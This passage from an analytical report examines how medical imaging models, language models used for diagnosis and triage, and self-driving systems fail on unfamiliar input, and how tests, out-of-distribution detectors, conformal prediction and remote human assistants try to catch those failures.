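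Matched cohorts let researchers test whether a model relies on chest drains without having to edit the images. They compare patients with and without drains whose lungs have collapsed to the same extent, preferably using X-rays from the same machine. If the model reports a collapsed lung in many patients who have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung, it is probably responding to the drain.

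Zech and colleagues applied the same idea to the training data. They built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from Mount Sinai and half from NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the distribution of pneumonia between the two hospitals was meant to change:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
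| 5% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the models did on patients from those two hospitals. The models probably weren't detecting pneumonia any better, because that should have improved their results in Indiana too. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but none of the four unbalanced models did better there than the balanced one.

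Heat maps are weaker evidence because they show where the model found a cue but not what the cue was. They colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the score. A bright patch over a collapsed lung may come from the drain lying across it. If the cue is a texture that the scanner adds to the whole image, the map may highlight the lungs and look reassuring. Zech and colleagues call such methods "inexact", and their maps had only seven rows and seven columns.

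A heat map is still a good way to decide what to test. The Covid-19 maps highlighted text markers and image corners, which gave researchers specific cues to remove or edit. DeGrave's team also used generative adversarial networks, which can turn an X-ray that a model classifies as negative into a similar one that it classifies as positive, so researchers can see what changed. These altered images and the drop in accuracy on outside images are much stronger evidence that the models relied on such cues than the heat maps alone.

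### Images that the system won't read

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, rejects photographs it classes as too poor to assess. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics and found that the photographs clinics could produce often didn't meet the system's quality thresholds. Lighting varied between clinics, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. Between 8% and 39% of images failed the quality check, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

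Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing. But the original study protocol required a referral to an ophthalmologist for every patient with a rejected photograph, which could mean an unnecessary trip and a lost day of work. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed these photographs along with the patient's records. The camera and software stayed the same, and this was probably the right change to make first.

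Rejected images also affect what an accuracy figure means. Suppose a system rejects 20% of photographs and detects 90% of the disease cases in the rest. If disease is equally common in both groups, the system alone has detected only 72% of all cases.

*Diabetic retinopathy screening with automated retinal image analysis* reports a sensitivity of 100% among 180 patients at a US primary care clinic, although 29% of results were inconclusive. The published percentages imply that 46 patients had a truly abnormal result, but the system gave only 39 patients a definite positive. The 100% therefore seems to count inconclusive results as positive. If only definite positives counted, sensitivity would be at most 85%. The higher figure is fair for a clinic that refers everyone with an inconclusive result, but the lower one is more appropriate for a clinic that just tells them to come back next year.

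### Rare and difficult findings

A disease that appears in one of every 10,000 X-rays will turn up only about five times in a test of 50,000. Researchers therefore have to collect cases from many hospitals, and the resulting test can't show how often the system would raise false alarms in ordinary work.

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, asked radiologists, trainees and AI models for a single diagnosis for each of 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. The cases were not strictly rare, since both radiologists who chose them had come across each one in the past five years. The two also chose only cases with a single clear diagnosis that the images alone could support, which may have favoured the radiologists being tested.

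*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro overtook the trainees within about three months, with a score of 57%. The same team then built a second version of the exam with 200 cases, which The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, but the main score also rewards justified confidence and deducts points for confident mistakes. The cases were hard even for the radiologists, who scored 989 out of 2,000 on that measure. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Companies have since released newer models, so the gap may now be smaller.

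Training a model specifically for medicine doesn't necessarily help with such cases. The Decoder reports that the medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. One reason may be the choice of training data. Foundation models for imaging learn from large collections of scans and can then do a range of tasks, but *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that most work on them concerns chest X-rays or a single type of scan. It also argues that open and general-purpose models tend to fail on complex cases, though it promotes a competing model.

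### Taking the image away

General AI models can answer a question about a scan correctly without using the scan. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six sets of questions, three of them medical, with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

On a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% correctly with the images and 44% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. That figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. Random guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting 20 points from both scores leaves 45.5 and 24, so about half of GPT-5.1's accuracy above chance didn't depend on the images. Some of that is legitimate, since a patient's age and symptoms often narrow down the diagnosis, but a hospital that wants software to read scans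 shouldn't count it as skill at reading them.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same set, it beat the leading models and scored over 10% better than radiologists. The questions evidently contained patterns that let the model infer the answers without the images.

To compare the models' use of images more fairly, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without an image, which removed about three quarters of the questions. On a microscopy set, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The method deletes questions that models guessed correctly by luck and keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so the remaining questions are unusually hard. The researchers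 therefore say the cleaned scores are good only for comparing the models they tested.

When the researchers asked about images they hadn't attached, the models still confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's invented findings tended towards disease, including melanoma and heart attacks. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a chatbot may therefore still diagnose skin cancer. Anyone investigating a false diagnosis by such a model should first check that the model received the image.

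*ABRA* (2026) took the opposite approach and gave models the correct findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then scored 1.00 and 0.98 on a task that involved marking abnormalities in an image viewer. When they had to find the abnormalities themselves, they scored 0.02 and 0.03, and the best of the ten models scored 0.25. The models could operate the viewer, so the main failure was in perception, which is the second of the five questions for classifying a failure.

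Researchers can also change the text that accompanies an image or how they present the image. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) pairs each image with a correct caption and a copy in which one medical term is wrong. Repeating such a test without the images would show whether the wording alone reveals the error. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that the newest general models were mostly good at judging whether medical images line up, but none exceeded 75% when the researchers presented the images as contours. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions and found large differences between types of image, so a good result on one type is weak evidence about another.

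### Evidence from routine use

Many of these tests are designed to find weaknesses, so they reveal little about how often image readers help. Direct evidence of benefit is scarce. Of the 34 FDA-cleared devices that Lunde linked to registered prospective trials, only 12 had posted results, and most of the studies were observational.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), one of the better prospective studies, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the Thai screening programme. Google's system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, while the retina specialists who checked the same images detected 85%, and both had a specificity of about 95%. So although the system rejected many photographs in some clinics, it was at least as accurate as the specialists. The study doesn't show how safe the system would be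 on its own, because it excluded patients if staff couldn't photograph both eyes, and the specialists' checks were a safeguard.

Image readers may also find disease that nobody was looking for. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on a multinational study that used AI on nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays and identified 209 previously undiagnosed lung cancers, or about one for every 2,400 X-rays. This could matter a great deal to those patients, but judging the overall benefit would also require the number of false alarms and an estimate of how many of the cancers radiologists would have found without AI.

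At the US primary care clinic with so many inconclusive results, 55% of patients referred to an eye specialist went within a year, compared with 19% in the past. There was no control group, so other changes at the clinic may explain some of the increase. But if the screening caused even half of the increase, it probably helped patients more than a small gain in accuracy would have.

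## Testing language models on atypical patient descriptions

Unlike a model that reads images, a language model relies on a person's description of the patient, and that description can be unusual in several ways. The disease may be rare, or a common disease may have misleading signs, such as jaw pain from a heart problem. The writer may leave out a key detail, bury it among irrelevant ones, or use words not found in textbooks. A familiar exam question also becomes unusual if someone removes the usual answer from the choices.

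### Exam questions without the usual answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set drawn from medical licensing exams, and replaced each correct choice with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68:

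| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. A gap in scores could mean that the models had memorised the answers, but there are several other possible explanations.

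Students also find this format harder. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That is a relative drop of about a third, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 10% for DeepSeek-R1. Memorisation of the exam is not a plausible explanation for the students' drop.

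Some altered questions may have no clear answer. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question asking what an unborn animal is called once it has developed its basic structure. Without "a fetus" among the choices, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable answer, since it is the stage just before. Medical exams often ask for the best next step, and a doctor who can't choose the best one may sensibly choose the second best. The clinician who checked the MedQA questions rejected 32 of them, but may have missed other ambiguous ones.

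The instruction can also be unclear. A model may take it to mean "pick the best of these", and *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models often answer this way. Wording also affected accuracy in Tam and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4o mini was right 38% of the time when the correct option read "Answer not found" and 48% when it read "None of the above". Training a small Llama model on other questions in this format raised its score from 29% to 58% on questions where "none of the above" was correct. Part of that gain probably came from the model choosing that option more often, because it got worse at questions where the option was wrong.

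None of these explanations requires the model to have seen the question before. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy. Perhaps they more often worked out an answer first and then noticed that it wasn't among the choices.

### A direct test for memory

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested for memorisation more directly by showing models only the answer choices and asking them to write the question. In the September 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus each reproduced about a quarter of the questions, as judged by another model. This is an imperfect test of memory because the answer choices can reveal much of the question, as when all four are rare blood disorders.

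Across 12 models, average accuracy was 81% on the questions the models couldn't reproduce and 88% on the ones they could. This suggests that memory doesn't explain most of their success, because if it did, they should have done badly on the questions they couldn't reproduce. Memory may account for some of the 7-point gap, though easy questions may also be easier to reproduce.

The models depended much more on seeing the answer choices. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them, average accuracy fell from 82% to 51%. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, but the published figures for lost accuracy imply that even its score fell from about 90% to 66%. The two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, lost the most, at 40 and 38 percentage points.

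These drops overstate the weakness, because some questions make little sense without their answer choices. One asks for the true statement about a particular milk tooth, when dozens of statements about that tooth would be true. A veterinarian checked 50 of the automated marks and agreed with 49, which is good evidence that the marking followed the answer key, but a doctor might still accept some of the answers marked wrong.

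So the weakness persists in models from mid-2026, although the later test isn't an exact repeat of the earlier one. There appears to be no published result from either test for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Changing the facts that decide the diagnosis

Removing an answer tests how a model handles exams. Changing a symptom is closer to medical practice, because the right diagnosis changes with it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an ordinary case and a copy in which a language model replaced the details that distinguish the disease from its closest rival, so that the rival became the correct diagnosis. The last column below covers only the pairs in which the model got the ordinary case right:

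| Model | Ordinary case right | Both cases right | Kept the old diagnosis after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% |

Physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96% valid, but no physicians took the test. The low scores on ordinary cases show how hard the test is. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary patients. The errors are still good evidence that the models often gave too little weight to the decisive symptom.

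The models may also be better at recognising a diagnosis than at producing it. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) accepted the new diagnosis. For each pair in the test, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or both must therefore have accepted the new diagnosis, yet both models usually failed to produce it themselves.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with drug warnings. Across 28 models, average accuracy was 58% when a changed fact made a warning apply and 37% when it made a warning no longer apply. Keeping an unnecessary warning is usually the safer mistake, but it can deny a patient a useful drug.

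### Difficult diagnoses and doctors

Doctors also struggle with unusual cases, so a model's score is hard to interpret without theirs for comparison. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, which tested GPT-4, Bard and other early models, includes a case in which 217 of 3,624 human respondents (6%) chose the right diagnosis. The most common answer was ulcerative colitis, with 34% of the votes.

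Models have matched or beaten doctors in some comparisons. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) cites a study in which doctors using a language model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups. On MedQA, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.7%, against 87% for human experts, but on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, both scored 83.8%, against 90% for the experts.

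The models' results on diagnostic problems are impressive, and a fair assessment has to include them alongside the altered exam questions. But in most of these comparisons, someone has already written up the patient's story as a tidy case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that such tests skip an important stage, in which the patient describes the problem and someone asks for missing details.

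### One patient in three versions

An investigator can test for several of these weaknesses by rewriting one case. Take the 45-year-old woman with an aching jaw from the start of this report, with one more symptom to make her case clearly urgent:

| Version | Description | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's summary | Woman, 45. Two days of jaw ache and nausea, worse on climbing stairs. The ache has now lasted half an hour at rest. | Possible heart attack: call an ambulance |
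| Her own words | "I'm 45 and my jaw's been aching for two days. I feel sick too. It's worse when I carry the washing upstairs, and now it's gone on for half an hour though I'm sitting down. My sister says it's stress. I'm at the dentist on Friday, can it wait?" | Possible heart attack: call an ambulance |
| Changed facts | Woman, 45. Two days of jaw ache, only when she bites on one back tooth. Stairs make no difference. Nausea began after she took ibuprofen on an empty stomach. | Probably a dental problem: see a dentist in the next day or two |

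A consistent model gives the same advice for the first two descriptions and different advice for the changed facts. If it suggests waiting for the dentist only when the woman describes the problem herself, her wording or her sister's opinion has caused the error. If it recommends an ambulance all three times, it probably recommends one for every jaw ache as a precaution, and it would pass a test that left out the changed facts.

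The investigator should ask several doctors to agree on the answers beforehand, run each version several times, and decide how to mark conditional advice. "Call an ambulance if the ache continues when you sit down" is a poor reply to the woman's own message, because she has already said it does, but it would be a reasonable first reply if she hadn't mentioned it.

A combined score that requires a model to get all three versions right will look low even if the model is fairly good. If a model is right 80% of the time on each version and its mistakes are unrelated, it gets all three right only 51% of the time.

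### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions.

Within weeks of ChatGPT Health's launch, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well it judged the urgency of 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). According to the study's log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini. They ran each case in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex, and asked ChatGPT Health to answer with one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now).

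The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. That figure comes from 33 of 64 replies about two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma. In 128 other replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it recommended the emergency room every time. It therefore seems weak at recognizing emergencies that are still developing, but two conditions are too few to estimate how common this weakness is.

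Missing details affected the advice more in mild cases. When patients could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health gave that advice in 66% of replies if the message included test results or other measurements, but in only 5% if it described symptoms alone. Remarks that played down the symptoms changed the advice in 13% of replies to borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care, compared with 3% without such a remark. These remarks made no significant difference in clearly urgent cases.

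Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases depended heavily on the format:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
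|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own words | One letter | 21% |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 50% |

Every free-text answer rated too low had been scored as C, meaning see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency room if a glucose or ketone test came back high. Two AI judges had to reduce each plan to one letter, and they often chose C. The models may also have given different advice in free text, and the experiment can't fully separate that effect from the effect of the judges' scoring.

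The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an asthma case the researchers wrote themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 replies when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Both Claude models got all 50 of their replies right.

The original asthma case without test results stayed difficult in every format. A doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubted that it was necessarily an emergency, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. The emergency label seems better justified for the version with test results, which includes a slightly raised carbon dioxide level. This is a warning sign in an asthma attack because fast breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide.

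Psychiatric cases produced a different pattern. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 cases. The models rated only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) too low, and 97% of all their errors were too cautious. Their stated confidence was high in all 23 missed emergencies, so a hospital couldn't have used it to catch them. Clinicians who rated the same cases agreed with one another only 63% of the time, so some of the models' "errors" are matters of opinion.

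Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25 points higher in overall accuracy than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but missed one more of the 28 emergencies. Higher overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a newer model is safer in emergencies.

### When members of the public ask the questions

The tests described so far used messages that researchers or models had written. Bean and colleagues instead gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked them what care they needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

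The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average when given the full scenarios directly, but people using the models did so less than 35% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, well below 95%, partly because users left out symptoms. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. But more was lost afterwards, when users left the right condition out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were poor at telling which ones were.

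Wording also affected the advice. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The study has two main limitations. The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) is somewhat encouraging. Google invited 5,960 US adults to a study comparing an ordinary chatbot with two designed to guide them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Users of the guided versions more often felt prepared, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive and about as safe. But users could feel prepared without understanding their problem, and the study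 had no group without a chatbot.

A better test would let the model ask questions before it gives advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's replies in advance, which would make the results easy to compare. Simulated patients are a cheaper substitute for real ones, but Bean and colleagues found them misleading. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real users did, and its results for individual scenarios didn't predict theirs. To learn how its chatbot will perform with the public, a company therefore still needs to test it with real people, including some who forget to mention the most important symptom.

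## Detecting unfamiliar input and handing over to a person

No test covers every street or patient, so developers add checks that run while the system is in use. When a check detects signs that the software is likely to be wrong, the system slows down, asks a person or declines to answer. Tesla's degradation detection is one such check, for poor visibility. A check may miss unfamiliar input, and the person who takes over may also make a mistake.

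### Four scores for unfamiliar input

A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer. It also has internal features *h*, the numbers in its second-to-last layer. Most checks use one or the other:

| Check | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | largest value of e^(*z*ₖ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ) | The classifier is less confident on unfamiliar input |
| Energy | *E* = −log Σ e^(*z*ⱼ) | Familiar input produces larger raw scores, so its energy is lower |
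| Distance from the training data | smallest value of (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ) | Unfamiliar input lands far from the average features *μ*ₖ of every class, given their normal spread *S* |
| Disagreement among models | *H*(average prediction) − average *H*(each prediction) | Models trained separately differ on unfamiliar input |

*H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.

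Softmax confidence is the simplest way to detect unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that it separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for one pair of photo collections. But the confidence score can be badly misleading. When they fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

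*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains why a very common type of network can be overconfident on unfamiliar input. The network's raw scores tend to grow with distance from the training data. If two answers score 2 and 1, the confidence in the first is 73%. If both scores grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, it rises to 99.995%, even though there is no more evidence for that answer.

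Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Energy also depends on the size of the scores, so it is −2.3 for 2 and 1 but −12.3 for 12 and 11. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* by Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), one familiar and one unfamiliar image had almost the same softmax confidence (1.00 and 0.99) but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. With each threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, softmax confidence missed 51% of unfamiliar images on average and energy missed 33%. But energy has a similar weakness far from the training data, because very large raw scores make an input look familiar.

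Distance checks fail when the network never learned the features that set the new input apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The distance check had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Using only the most informative features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average in larger tests, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images.

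Disagreement between models can help distinguish unfamiliar cases from ambiguous ones. If two models both give a diagnosis a 50% chance, both rate the case as ambiguous, and their disagreement is zero. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. The check fails when the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same data. Li and colleagues point out that models converge as training data grows, so disagreement shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

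They argue more broadly that a classifier's doubt about which label to choose differs from doubt about whether any label fits. A classifier may assign low confidence to a photograph of two familiar objects but high confidence to one of an unfamiliar object. Across 14 image models, softmax, energy and similar scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at a 5% false-alarm rate.

That is a serious problem for anyone who needs to detect new diseases or objects. It matters less if the aim is to catch likely mistakes, since an ambiguous but familiar X-ray is also a good reason to ask a doctor. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93 on a standard set of familiar photographs. Some unfamiliar input shouldn't trigger an alarm. A hospital that buys a new scanner mostly wants software that reads the new images correctly. Li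 and colleagues found that training a network to be unsure about outliers can make it worse at this.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The method needs a sample of *n* past cases with known answers, which the model didn't train on. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the general procedure, which works like this for an X-ray classifier:

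1. For each past case, compute an error score *s*, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the acceptable error rate. Call it *q*.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is at most *q*.

With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th smallest score. If *q* is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. For a new X-ray with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 10% for cancer, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

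The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − *α*

The guarantee on the error rate holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce sets of answers too large to be useful. With too few past cases, the method may have to include every possible answer. For example, 99 cases aren't enough to guarantee an error rate of 0.5%.

The guarantee requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if they are all drawn independently from the same population. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that standard conformal prediction therefore does not cover many shifts that happen over time or between environments. So the guarantee can fail when a hospital replaces its scanner or a new disease arrives. A prediction set also can never include a disease that isn't on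 the model's list of possible answers.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all patients. Suppose a hospital tests 950 adults and 50 children. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 875 adults (92%) and only 25 children (50%), and overall coverage would still be 90%. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that no conformal method can generally guarantee exact coverage for each specific kind of case. A hospital can calibrate separately for children, but it needs enough past cases and has to identify the group in advance. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with just one diagnosis, which a hospital would be most tempted to accept without a doctor's review.

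### When nearly every alarm is false

Like sepsis on a quiet ward, unfamiliar input is rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For a million inputs:

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 49,950 |
| No alarm | 50 | 949,050 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms (1.9%) are real. If the detector caught 40% of unfamiliar inputs, slightly above the average for softmax-type scores in tests by Li and colleagues, 0.8% of alarms would be real.

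The detector in the table could have a high AUROC, about 0.99, if its scores follow two bell curves of equal width. But Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC isn't ideal when one class is much more common than the other. For half its alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 familiar inputs while still catching 95% of unfamiliar ones.

Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen for only about 1 in 8,000 familiar inputs. But consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so one false alarm is often followed by another. Requiring more alarms also delays detection. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests a detector that adds up evidence over successive steps. Its delay was 8.2 steps when it was given an exact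 description of how the data would change and 12.4 steps when it was given none, which is the more realistic case for a strange situation on the road. If each step took a tenth of a second, a car at 65 mph would travel about 12 metres further during the extra delay.

Whether 1.9% is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. Slowing a car slightly is worthwhile if missing an unfamiliar input is more than about 50 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, which seems plausible near pedestrians. Paging a doctor 50 times for one real problem is much harder to justify.

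### How a remote assistant released a stopped car

Waymo's cars send a request to a remote human assistant when the software's confidence is low. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants answer specific requests and don't watch the cars continuously. The software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

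On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading students and requested help. According to the NTSB, the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far. The human assistant's answer was wrong, but nobody has published what they could see. The car was facing the bus from the other side of a five-lane road, and other vehicles were driving past. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) incorrectly describes the car as waiting behind the bus. Strobing lights are dark part of the time, so they could look switched off in a still image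 or short clip. Waymo and the school district have since been testing how the lights appear in different conditions.

The question was also poorly designed. It combined two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. It apparently had no option for "I can't tell".

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry into seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises two other possible explanations: the assistant may have lacked a US driving licence, or may have seen outdated images because of a slow connection. Both seem unlikely. Waymo's assistants without US licences work overseas, and the median delay for its US centres is about 150 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters when a bus is standing still with its lights on.

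The report's third question, why the car followed unsafe advice, is much better. All seven companies claimed their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's software may still ignore such advice in other cases, but this failure shows that the safeguard isn't dependable.

A simple calculation shows how the software could weigh such an answer. Suppose (the figures are invented) the car's own perception gives a 95% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer wrongly 2% of the time. The odds are 19 to 1 before the answer. A "No" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98:

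19 × 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.39

That is still a 28% chance that the signals are active, which is far too high for the car to drive past a school bus. The car should stay stopped and ask again, preferably with a different assistant answering. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute.

Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car asking for help could count as Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. The label fits poorly because a Level 2 driver supervises the road throughout, while Waymo's remote assistants only answer questions. But he is right that a single input can decide what the car does, so investigators need the images the assistant saw, the answer, the response time, and the car's own estimate before and after the answer. They also need to know how often assistants answer correctly, but all seven companies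 refused to tell the senator even how often their cars ask for help.

### Why the queue grew in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to a human assistant for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in traffic.

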